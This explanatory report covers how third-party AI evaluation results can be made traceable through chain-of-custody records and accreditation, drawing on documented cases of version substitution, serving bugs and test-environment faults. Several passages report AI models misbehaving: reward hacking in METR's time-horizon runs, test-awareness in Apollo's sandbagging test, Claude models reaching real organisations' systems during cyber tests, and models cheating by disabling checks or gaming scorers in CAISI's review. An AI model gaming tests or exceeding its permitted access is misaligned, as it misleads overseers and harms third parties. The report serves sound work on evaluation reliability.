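# Chain of custody and accreditation for third-party AI evaluation results

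## What a reported evaluation result claims

Chain of custody and accreditation are established ways to make a test result believable to people who did not watch the test. A chain of custody is an unbroken, signed record of what a laboratory tested, who held it, and what anyone did to it between receipt and report. Accreditation is formal recognition by an authorized body that a laboratory is competent to carry out particular tests. Forensic science and drug testing rely on both. Applied to artificial intelligence, they would give officials grounds to believe or doubt an outside body's report of a model's score on a safety test.

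An evaluation is a set of tasks that a tester gives a model. *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guidance for outside testers, uses the term this way. The network is a group of nine countries and the European Union. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether a model can find a flaw in a piece of software. Others measure how readily a model helps with a harmful request. The developer is the company that trained the model and usually controls access to it. An evaluator is an organisation other than the developer that tests the model and reports the result. A regulator is a public body that must make a decision based on that report.

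Regulators now depend on third-party results largely because the alternatives are poor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the details that matter are confidential and take expertise to interpret; companies that check their own work have a patchy record in other industries, and governments may lack the staff and speed to do all the checking. Legislators have also started to rely on outside evaluators. In September 2026 California's governor signed one law setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*).

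### Six claims in one sentence

Suppose an evaluator reports that a named version of a model solved 62% of a 500-task test, with five attempts, or trials, at each task, for 2,500 trials in total. In reporting this, the evaluator makes at least six claims: that the answers came from a particular set of weights; that the servers ran those weights in a particular way; that the prompts and settings were the stated ones; that the tasks and scoring rule were the stated ones; that the evaluator kept the runs it should have kept; and that the organisation named on the cover did the work. Usually no single party is in a position to know whether all six are true.

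A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a snapshot (or checkpoint) is one fixed set of weights, saved at one moment. The developer knows which snapshot was tested, but the evaluator often doesn't, because it sends text to an interface over the internet and gets text back with a model name attached. An evaluator that holds the weight files can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and anyone else with the file can compute the hash again and compare. For a closed model, the evaluator and the regulator both have to trust the developer's statement of which snapshot was tested. It also matters which snapshot the developer provides for testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that until recently outside tests often covered only the final checkpoint, shortly before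 release. Some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, when staff use a model inside the company.

A model's answers depend on its serving configuration as well as its weights. This configuration includes numerical precision, inference software, the system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's text), filters, and the routing that decides which machine or model handles a request. Whoever runs the servers knows these details. The International Network warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, and that rounding the weights to save memory, or a bug in the inference software, can degrade a model in ways that are hard to detect from an overall score. It advises evaluators to try a few tasks first and compare the results with scores that the developer or others have published. That should catch gross faults, but it is less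 reliable when the developer is the party in doubt, because the comparison scores may come from the company that runs the servers.

The evaluator knows most of the prompts and settings firsthand. Settings include sampling parameters (which control how random the output is), reasoning effort, token budget (how much text the model may read and write), tools, and number of attempts. Many tests also run the model in a scaffold, or harness, which is software that lets it use tools and act in repeated steps. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains on its engineering pages that such tests measure the model and scaffold together. These choices can change a score substantially. In one set of British cyber tests, ten times the token budget raised performance by up to 59%. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) therefore treats "configuration" as the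 exact system and conditions, beyond the model name, and asks evaluators to report tools, scaffold, safeguards and budget. A regulator learns these details only if the evaluator records them. The evaluator has only partial knowledge of reasoning effort, because it can request "high" but the developer decides what the servers do with the request.

In the claim about tasks and scoring, "solved 62%" is ambiguous. It could mean that 1,550 of the 2,500 attempts succeeded, or that the model solved 310 of the 500 tasks at least once in five tries, a measure called pass@5. In the second case, between 310 and 1,550 attempts succeeded, so the success rate per attempt is between 12.4% and 62%. Conversely, a model with an independent 62% chance on every attempt at every task would have a pass@5 of 1 − 0.38⁵, or about 99%. Readers need pass@5 if they are worried about an attacker who can keep retrying,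 and the average success rate per attempt if they will ask the model only once.

Chance adds to the ambiguity. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95% confidence interval, the range to expect from a different set of similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%. For a score of 62% on 500 tasks, the range is roughly 58% to 66% if the model either always or never solves a given task. Running each task five times narrows the range if results vary between trials, but it is never as informative as running 2,500 different tasks.

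Outsiders mostly cannot check which tasks an evaluator used or how it marked them unless the test is public. Evaluators have good reason to keep tasks private, since published questions leak into the training data of later models and some questions describe weapons or attacks. ISED's answer is layered disclosure, with more detail for governments and designated bodies than for the public. A regulator may therefore be able to see tasks that a rival laboratory or a journalist has to take on trust.

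Each attempt leaves a transcript, the full log of the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Evaluators usually have unreported transcripts beyond the 2,500 in the headline figure, from debugging or from prompts they later dropped. The International Network wants every log tagged with its purpose. It also wants evaluators to tune their prompts on different tasks from the ones they report. As a starting point, it suggests 2 to 5 items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final result, which on a 500-task test would leave 100 to 150 tasks for the headline score. If a score covers all 500 tasks, only the evaluator knows for certain whether it did no tuning, tuned on other material, or tuned on the same tasks it reported. The network counts this last practice among the most common and consequential mistakes.

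A regulator checking who did the work can confirm that an organisation exists and ask who paid it, but it is harder to find out how far the developer shaped the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues report that when developers give outsiders non-public access, they typically do so under bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, which helps, but the reader still has to rely on the evaluator's own statement.

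### Error, selection and substitution

A reported score of 62% can be misleading because of honest error, selective reporting or deliberate substitution, and a safeguard against one of these may be useless against another.

A reported result can be wrong even when everyone involved is honest. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that a failed task may reflect an ambiguous instruction or a broken harness rather than the model's ability. If a missing file makes 40 of the 500 tasks impossible, it can lower the model's score by up to eight percentage points. Trained staff can prevent or catch such errors, as can a reviewer who reads the transcripts of failed attempts or another laboratory that tests the same model and gets a different result. Good records are very useful here, because everyone involved wants to find the mistake.

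Selective reporting misleads readers through the choice of which numbers to publish, even though every published number is true. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) observe in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* that companies use evaluations as marketing, offer them as tools of governance and cite them for or against regulation, all at the same time. These uses give companies a motive to report selectively. A developer may want a high score on a coding test but a low one on a test of whether its model helps with weapons.

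Rerunning the whole test and keeping the best result raises the score only slightly. With 2,500 attempts, chance moves the average by at most about one percentage point (one standard deviation), so the best of ten reruns would beat the typical one by about 1.5 points. Choosing among prompts, budgets or scoring rules after seeing the results can raise the score far more. The natural safeguard is preregistration, in which the evaluator fixes its experiments and its draft form of reporting before it starts on the model, and afterwards lists every run, including the discarded ones. Developers' own reporting falls short of this. Many of OpenAI's published results omit the number of trials, according to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, and Anthropic has switched between averages of five and ten trials on the same test. Outsiders can't rule out cherry-picking, though neither practice is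 evidence of it.

Deliberate substitution means that someone swaps the thing under test, or the record of it. A developer could route the evaluator's requests to a different snapshot from the one customers will get. An evaluator could invent transcripts for trials it never ran. More paperwork does little to prevent this, because the person lying also fills in the paperwork. Better protection comes from evidence that a liar would struggle to produce, such as a hardware-signed record of which software and data were loaded (an attestation), together with penalties that make the attempt not worth the risk. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, according to how much they rely on the company's word. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the top level. Brundage and colleagues judge the upper two levels not yet feasible and place the best of current practice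 at level one.

Error and substitution can be hard to tell apart. If a provider drops to lower numerical precision at busy hours and the evaluator's run falls within those hours, the transcripts will look the same whether an engineer forgot to mention the change or a manager arranged it.

### Testing, certification and accreditation

Testing produces a result, here the 62%. Certification is a third party's statement that a product, person or management system meets a standard. It therefore needs a pass mark, and a regulator cannot tell from the 62% whether the model is safe enough. Some of the bodies in current American proposals would certify in this sense. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, for example, describes verification organisations that could certify models against specific claims or requirements. In accreditation, an accreditation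 body examines whether a laboratory can do the work, in most fields against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. It then lists the specific tests for which it found the laboratory competent, and this list is called the scope of accreditation. A laboratory accredited to test for lead in drinking water is not thereby accredited to measure pesticides.

The accreditation body vouches for the laboratory, the laboratory issues the report, and the regulator acts on the report without repeating the test. None of them vouches for the developer, who supplies the model snapshot to be tested. Even a competent laboratory can test the wrong snapshot, so accreditation needs to be accompanied by a chain of custody.

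Accreditation also depends on settled methods, and AI evaluation has few. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are talking about verifying and auditing before the science can support it. She argues that companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that no agreed method exists for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Her objection seems strongest for that kind of risk and weaker for simpler measurements, since a laboratory could plausibly show that it counts solved tasks correctly.

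### Traceable results and valid tests

If all six claims hold, the result is traceable, meaning that a reader can follow it back to known weights, settings and runs. Traceability does not make the test valid. A test is valid if it measures what its users take it to measure, and documentation cannot ensure that. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) states that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests that policymakers ask what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. For example, a high score on mathematical olympiad problems does not establish expert-level mathematical reasoning in general.

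SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks that the whole industry used to report progress, is an example of a test that stopped measuring what it was meant to measure. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI withdrew its support for the test, which it had published in 2024. OpenAI examined the tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of those had faulty checks that rejected working solutions, or about one task in six across the whole set. These checks lowered scores, but scores were also inflated because some of the problems and their solutions had appeared in models' training data. An evaluator could therefore have documented a score perfectly without knowing how much of it reflected skill.

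Good records sometimes expose an invalid result. The evaluator METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. According to OpenAI's playbook, human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut without doing the intended work, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when those successes were excluded.

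Other threats are harder to detect. When Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose, the model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test. Apollo could see this because it had access to the reasoning. The International Network cautions that a model may also recognise a test without writing so, in which case even a complete transcript would not show it.

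## How version, prompt and setting differences have changed results

Published scores for several well-known models came from a different model, setup or test than readers assumed. Few of these cases look like fraud. The differences in results ranged from a fraction of a percentage point to thirty places in a ranking, and more than once customers noticed the problem before any tester did.

### A different model under a familiar name

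LMArena ranks chat models by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, an entry under that name immediately ranked second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The software developer Simon Willison reported the ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then added a correction because Meta's announcement had attributed the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model it had released.

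LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. In them, the experimental version consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then added the released version. It ranked 32nd, below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by the count of a user quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The thirty-place gap may overstate the difference in quality, because models in the middle of a crowded ranking can have similar ratings.

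Meta had partly disclosed the switch. It had entered the model as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and the ranking's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, according to heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The word "Experimental" and one phrase in Meta's announcement indicated the change, but a careful reader still missed it. LMArena complained, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters.

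Two scores for OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, differed by about 15 percentage points, and the gap had several possible causes. OpenAI reported 25.2% when it previewed o3 on 20 December 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The next-best model scored about 2%. In April 2025 Epoch AI, the research institute behind FrontierMath, tested the newly released o3 and got around 10%.

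In December, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said the high figure came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did a great deal of computing on each problem (quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*). OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched what Epoch later found. Epoch suggested that the scores might differ because OpenAI had used a stronger scaffold, more computing, or a different set of problems, 180 of them against Epoch's 290 (reprinted in GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers*, 2025). Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI staff member, added that the company had optimised the released model for everyday use and speed, so it differed from the one demonstrated in December (Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*).

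A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 were solved. If the set of 290 contained all of the original 180, a model that solved those 45 and none of the new ones would still have scored about 16%. In that case, the new problems could explain at most nine or ten of the fifteen missing points, and the rest would have to come from differences in the model, the computing or the scaffold. The published figures don't show how much each of these contributed.

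Both models are now outdated, and reporting practice has changed somewhat since. LMArena updated its policies for model providers and decided to score only the unmodified Maverick. Epoch AI, which had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that the company was sponsoring FrontierMath, promised better disclosure in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. In its 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks outside evaluators for the exact configuration.

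A developer can also keep training a model without changing its name. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. An early checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer checkpoint in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A regulator who knew only the model's name would have two success rates for it, 30% and 60%. With only ten attempts each, two equally able checkpoints would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time by chance. A second range gives better evidence of a real change, because the newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and no earlier model had completed it at all.

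### The same weights on different servers

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three bugs in how it served the models. One bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Learn Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial condensed copy of the company's account, says this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August. A routine change to how the servers shared traffic then made the problem much worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

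Another bug corrupted the choice of tokens, the fragments of text that a model writes one at a time, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The remaining bug, in the compiler for Google's TPU chips, sometimes excluded the most probable next token, so the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

The effect on a score depends on how badly the affected requests go wrong. If all 2,500 of the evaluator's attempts fell in the worst hour, 16% of them (400) went to the wrong servers, and those 400 succeeded half as often as the others, a true score of 62% would come out at about 57%. At the earlier rate of 0.8%, on the same assumption, the score would fall by a quarter of a point, which nobody would notice.

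The extent of the misrouting also depended on which company's service was used to reach the model. At its peak, the misrouting affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% through Google's. It could therefore have affected an evaluator testing Sonnet 4 through Anthropic but not one testing it through Google on the same afternoon.

Anthropic's own evaluations were not sensitive enough to detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for the detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs. It has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the live service. Careful notes would not have revealed the fault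 to an evaluator at the time. However, a record of each run's date, hour and platform would have helped the evaluator work out which runs to repeat once Anthropic published the dates a few weeks later.

Models with public weights raise a similar difficulty because many companies can serve the same files. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, releases the weights of its Kimi models and checks how well other companies run them. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* focuses on tool calls, the structured requests a model makes to run a search or a piece of code. Moonshot sends each company 4,000 requests and compares the responses with those of its own service. It counts how many tool calls have the required format and checks whether the model calls tools for the same requests as Moonshot's version does.

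In November 2025, results for one Kimi model, K2 0905, varied widely depending on which service or software ran it. Moonshot's own service and five outside companies produced correctly formatted calls every time, while six other services or software packages did so between 72% and 76% of the time. Groq, which serves models on its own chips, scored 100% for format but only 69.5% for calling tools on the right occasions. Nebius, another host, scored 50.6% on the second measure.

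The second score is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of two proportions: how many of the host's tool calls Moonshot's service also made, and how many of Moonshot's calls the host also made. A model that answers with some randomness won't agree perfectly even with itself. Moonshot's service, tested repeatedly against itself, averaged 84% and never fell below 82.7%, so Moonshot accepts anything above 80%. Nebius made 644 calls against Moonshot's 1,274, with an F1 of 50.6%. The two must have coincided on about 485 calls, so the copy at Nebius missed more than 60% of the calls the original made.

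These figures don't translate directly into points on a capability test, since a good scaffold may let the model retry a malformed call. They also come from a developer that competes with the companies it is grading. But the causes Moonshot describes are ordinary engineering problems, such as outdated software or failure to enforce the required format. An engineer who tried to reproduce Moonshot's results with vLLM, a widely used serving program, traced part of the problem to the chat template, the file that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends using copies of the model with templates newer than a certain update. An evaluator could therefore use the right weights, prove it with a hash, and still test the model on incorrectly formatted conversations.

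Moonshot has since widened its checks. In Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* the company says that a significant share of the odd benchmark scores people reported came from wrong sampling parameters, and that its own interface now enforces the right ones when the model reasons at length. It still found widespread differences between its service and others. The newer suite includes a mathematics test with very long answers, because short tests can hide the damage done by rounding the weights. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. That seems affordable for an evaluator, although the comparison only works if the reference service is itself sound. (Statistical tests for a substituted model are a later subject.)

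### Settings on a fixed model

Even with the right weights on healthy servers, some of the evaluator's choices change the score a lot. The clearest measurements concern the token budget. In the British result mentioned earlier, ten times the budget produced a gain of up to 59%. When AISI tested Mythos Preview on its cyber ranges, it allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. The model was still improving when it reached that limit, and AISI expects it would have kept improving with more tokens. A success rate from such a test therefore applies only to that budget, and an attacker with more money may do better.

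Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes user complaints about Claude Code, the company's coding tool, to changes it made to three other settings in the spring of 2026. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because high effort sometimes made the program appear to freeze. Its internal tests had found only slightly lower intelligence on most tasks at medium effort, but users thought the tool had become less capable, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

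The second change was meant to reduce computation by clearing Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program clear it at every later turn too. Claude kept working while losing track of why it had chosen its actions, and it became forgetful and repetitive. The fault was in the scaffold, not the model's weights. The code had passed human review and automated tests, and two unrelated internal experiments made the fault hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause after it began investigating.

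In the last change, on 16 April, Anthropic added one instruction to the system prompt, telling the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no harm in several weeks of testing. When it later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

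A modest test is likely to miss a 3% drop. Suppose the drop is three percentage points, and an evaluator runs the 500-task test before and after such a change. With one attempt per task, each score has a standard deviation of about two points from chance alone, so a three-point fall could easily be luck. With five attempts per task, the same fall would be fairly good evidence that something had changed.

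None of these changes affected the API, the interface through which programs send requests directly to the model. An evaluator who used the API with their own scaffold in March would have measured a more capable system than the one Claude Code's users were using. An evaluator who instead used Claude Code as the scaffold, with its default settings, and wrote "Opus 4.6" in the report would have attributed Claude Code's faults to the model.

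Prompt format can also change results, though the evidence for this is weaker. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* warns that models trained with a particular chat template may fail badly on raw text, and that even small details such as the spacing between tokens can change results considerably. It offers no new measurements.

The International Network's guidance recommends using the same prompts and settings for every model only when scoring answers. Choosing the prompts and settings that models use to produce those answers is harder, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and a low score would then be weak evidence of what the second model can do. A regulator who wants to rank products has reason to prefer identical conditions, while one who is worried about misuse needs to see each model at its best. The same model can properly get two different scores, as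 long as each is reported with the conditions that produced it.

### Faults in the test environment

The environment is everything the model can reach during a test, such as files, machines, accounts and sometimes the internet. In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten its hardest cyber range, a well-defended simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists this extra access among the reasons not to read the result as a forecast of attacks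 on real companies.

The number of successes doesn't show how much the head start helped. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures help a little, because if it began with the same extra access, that access was not enough on its own. Repeating the runs with the error corrected would give the clearest answer. The phrase "every completed run" also needs a note. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its runs, but GPT-6 Astra finished 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-6 Astra's success rate is 100% or 92%, depending on whether the interrupted run counts.

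AISI disclosed its error along with the result, but Anthropic discovered a more serious one long after the event. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, revealed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test environments, which an outside partner had built, connected to the internet.

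Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have had access to the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts that staff found in August while assembling material for the evaluator METR, and that set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no further case of similar severity. The four incidents came from only seven runs, too few to change a large average much. But anyone who relied on the written description of those tests would have believed for months that the models were working in a sealed environment.

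The transcripts could also be interpreted in more than one way. In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing their surroundings as a simulation. By September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing they were in a simulation and that they had acted recklessly.

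Internet access is a problem for the score only when the access a model has differs from the access described in the report. In a separate exercise, AISI deliberately enabled it for 122 runs with seven models because a capable human attacker would have it too, though that exercise also led to an incident.

A model may also use its access to get round the task. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reviewed its past transcripts to see how often this had happened. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluator has implemented it. The definition does not mention the model's motives. Some models had found published solutions online, and others had satisfied the automatic scorer without doing the work. In one case, CAISI had left the answer in a configuration file that the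 models could open.

Successful cheating was mostly rare. It accounted for 0.3% of attempts on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and about the same on the programming test SWE-bench Verified. It accounted for 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which asks models to exploit known software flaws. If 4.8% of the 2,500 attempts in the running example had succeeded by cheating, counting them as failures would lower the score from 62% to about 57%.

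CAISI examined five models on SWE-bench Verified and found that one, OpenAI's o4-mini, passed 5 of 498 tasks by disabling checks or writing code to suit the tests. These passes added one percentage point to its score. CAISI found no successful case among the other four models, so such passes affect comparisons between models more than the average across all five suggests.

CAISI treats these rates as lower bounds because they omit any cheating that all three of its AI reviewers missed. There were too many transcripts for people to read, so the AI reviewers scored each one for signs of cheating, and staff checked the successes that were flagged. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that the reviewers also received the intended solution, which makes an unintended one easier to spot. Cheating may become more common as models improve. CAISI cites researchers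 at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who built impossible versions of common tests and found that some leading models cheated on most of them, and that more capable models generally cheated more.

### What a good record would have exposed

In the table, a good record identifies the snapshot, host, settings and intended environment, and includes every transcript. "Yes" means a competent reader could have found the discrepancy from that record, without a second test or an admission from the developer. The next section describes the contents of such a record.

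| Case | Cause | Size of the gap | Would a good record alone have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, 2025 | Customised version, different from the release | 2nd place against 32nd | Yes |
| o3 on FrontierMath, 2024–25 | Different version; possibly computing, scaffold and problem set | 25.2% against about 10% | Yes, though not how much each cause contributed |
| Two Mythos Preview checkpoints, 2026 | Further training under the same name | 3 of 10 against 6 of 10 | Yes |
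| Claude server bugs, 2025 | Misrouting and faulty token selection | Up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour | No, but times and platforms would identify suspect runs later |
| Kimi K2 0905 on different hosts, 2025 | Serving software and configuration | Correctly formatted tool calls from 100% down to 72% | No; it took a comparison with a reference service |
| Claude Code changes, 2026 | Lower reasoning effort, scaffold bug, system prompt | 3% on one evaluation, from the prompt change | Partly: the effort and prompt changes, probably not the bug |
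| Zero Energy cyber range, 2026 | Extra starting access | Unknown; 12 of 12 runs succeeded with it | Only if it captured the access the models actually had |
| Claude cyber tests, 2026 | Unintended internet connection | Seven runs | Yes, once someone searched the right transcripts |
| CAISI's review of agent tests, 2025 | Models getting round the task | 0.3% to 4.8% of attempts, at least | Yes, with a review of the transcripts |

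## The custody record for an evaluation run

Decades ago, US regulators set out what a test record should contain for studies on laboratory animals and for tests of employees' urine. In both cases, they planned for disputed results and for the possibility that someone filling in the record would lie. Most of their requirements have a counterpart in AI evaluation, but some of the most useful ones are hard to apply there.

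### Two bottles and one form

US federal agencies and transport companies test workers for drugs under rules from the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Transportation. For each test, a collector fills in the Federal Drug Testing Custody and Control Form. Each form has a unique specimen number, which is also on the bottle seals.

In a urine test, the worker shows identification, leaves coats and bags outside and provides at least 45 ml of urine. The collector checks within four minutes that the sample is between 90 and 100 °F, because urine outside that range may be diluted or someone else's. With the worker watching, the collector pours at least 30 ml into one bottle and at least 15 ml into another, then puts a numbered seal over each cap. The worker initials the seals and signs a statement that the sample is genuine and the numbers match. The collector signs too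 and sends both bottles to a laboratory with a copy of the form. Couriers don't have to sign anything, since a broken seal would show that someone had opened the package.

At the laboratory, staff inspect the seals, check that the number on the bottle matches the number on the form, and sign for the delivery. If the numbers differ, they reject the specimen without testing it. Smaller faults can be corrected. For example, a collector who printed their name but forgot to sign can supply a signed statement afterwards.

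The laboratory tests the first bottle and leaves the second sealed. A positive result goes to a physician, who asks the worker about innocent explanations such as a prescription. If the physician upholds the result, the worker has 72 hours to request a test of the second bottle, the split specimen, at a different certified laboratory. The second laboratory looks for any trace of the drug instead of applying the original cutoff, because the concentration can fall in storage. Under the transport rules, the physician cancels the test if the second laboratory can't confirm the drug. Laboratories keep positive specimens frozen for at least a year.

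The signatures are stronger evidence than ordinary paperwork because the person with the most to lose from a false record watched the bottles being sealed. The second bottle lets an outsider repeat the test on the same material. An AI evaluator could adopt the signatures fairly easily by having the developer sign for the model it supplied. Setting aside a second copy of the model for an outsider to test is much harder when the developer holds the only copies.

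### Rats, batches and archives

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories was once the largest contract toxicology laboratory in the United States. Companies paid it to test drugs, pesticides and other chemicals on animals, and sent its reports to regulators as evidence of safety. In 1976 Adrian Gross, a pathologist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), became suspicious of one of its rat studies. Investigators found that staff had replaced dead rats with new ones without recording it, and had reported results for blood and urine tests that nobody ran. Regulators later audited hundreds of the laboratory's studies and judged about seven in ten invalid. A jury convicted three former employees of fraud in 1983.

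The FDA had found serious faults at other laboratories too. In 1978 it issued its Good Laboratory Practice rules, which form Part 58 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Section 58.105 covers the "test article", the substance under study. The laboratory or the sponsoring company must determine the identity, strength, purity and composition of every batch, and check that the substance stays stable. Containers must carry a name or code, a batch number and any expiry date. For studies longer than four weeks, the laboratory must keep a reserve sample of each batch so that a chemist can later check what the rats received.

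The rules also require a written protocol for each study, and the study director must sign, date and explain every change to it. Staff who correct an entry must leave the original legible and give a reason. A quality assurance unit, separate from the people running the study, inspects the work, and one named person looks after the archive. For a study that supports an application to the FDA, the laboratory must keep its records for at least two years after approval or five years after submission, whichever is shorter. If a laboratory refuses an inspection, the FDA won't consider the study.

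These records make lying more laborious, though still possible. Someone who invents a rat study also has to invent feeding records, tissue samples and a batch history, some of which may conflict with what a supplier or the sponsor has on file. An AI evaluation also leaves records outside the evaluator's control, such as the developer's server logs and the bill for the tokens used.

### The AI record, from protocol to archive

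The evaluator with 500 tasks and five attempts at each starts its custody record before it has access to the model, with a protocol that fixes the tasks, prompts, number of attempts and scoring rule. The protocol should also specify whether "solved 62%" means the average over attempts or pass@5, and how the evaluator will treat crashed attempts and broken tasks. If the evaluator files the protocol with the regulator, it can't quietly choose the more flattering definition later.

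The next entry is a receipt for access, much as a laboratory signs for a bottle. It records the date and time, the account, the model name the developer supplied, and any special permissions, such as disabled safeguards or access to the model's reasoning. If the developer switches to a newer checkpoint partway through the run, the evaluator writes a second receipt. The two Mythos Preview checkpoints would therefore have separate entries, even though they share a name.

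The record then identifies the model. An evaluator that has the weight files records a hash of each file. Otherwise, it records the most specific identifier it can get, since a name such as "latest" may point to different snapshots at different times. The developer should sign a statement linking that identifier to a snapshot, and say whether customers will get the same snapshot.

The developer, or whichever company runs the servers, must also supply most of the serving configuration, including the chat template. Good Laboratory Practice would add a check on stability, which the evaluator could do by rerunning a small fixed set of tasks at the start, middle and end of the test. This would catch only large faults, because with 100 attempts in each check, chance alone could easily move the score by ten points.

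Evaluators can record the test code's commit hash, a fingerprint that version-control software computes from a project's files. The hash identifies the exact scaffold and scoring code, provided that someone keeps the files. It doesn't cover outside libraries that the code downloads or the settings of the machine it runs on. The Claude cyber tests that had an unintended internet connection could have had correct commit hashes. Evaluators therefore need to record the environment separately, including what the model could reach over the network.

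The record should include the exact text of each prompt sent, because an unfilled template may hide a formatting fault. It should also include all the settings, both the evaluator's choices and the defaults, because a company can change a default, as Anthropic did with reasoning effort in Claude Code. Even with a complete record, no one can replay the run word for word. The International Network notes that answers still vary when the randomness setting is zero, because of effects such as how the provider batches requests.

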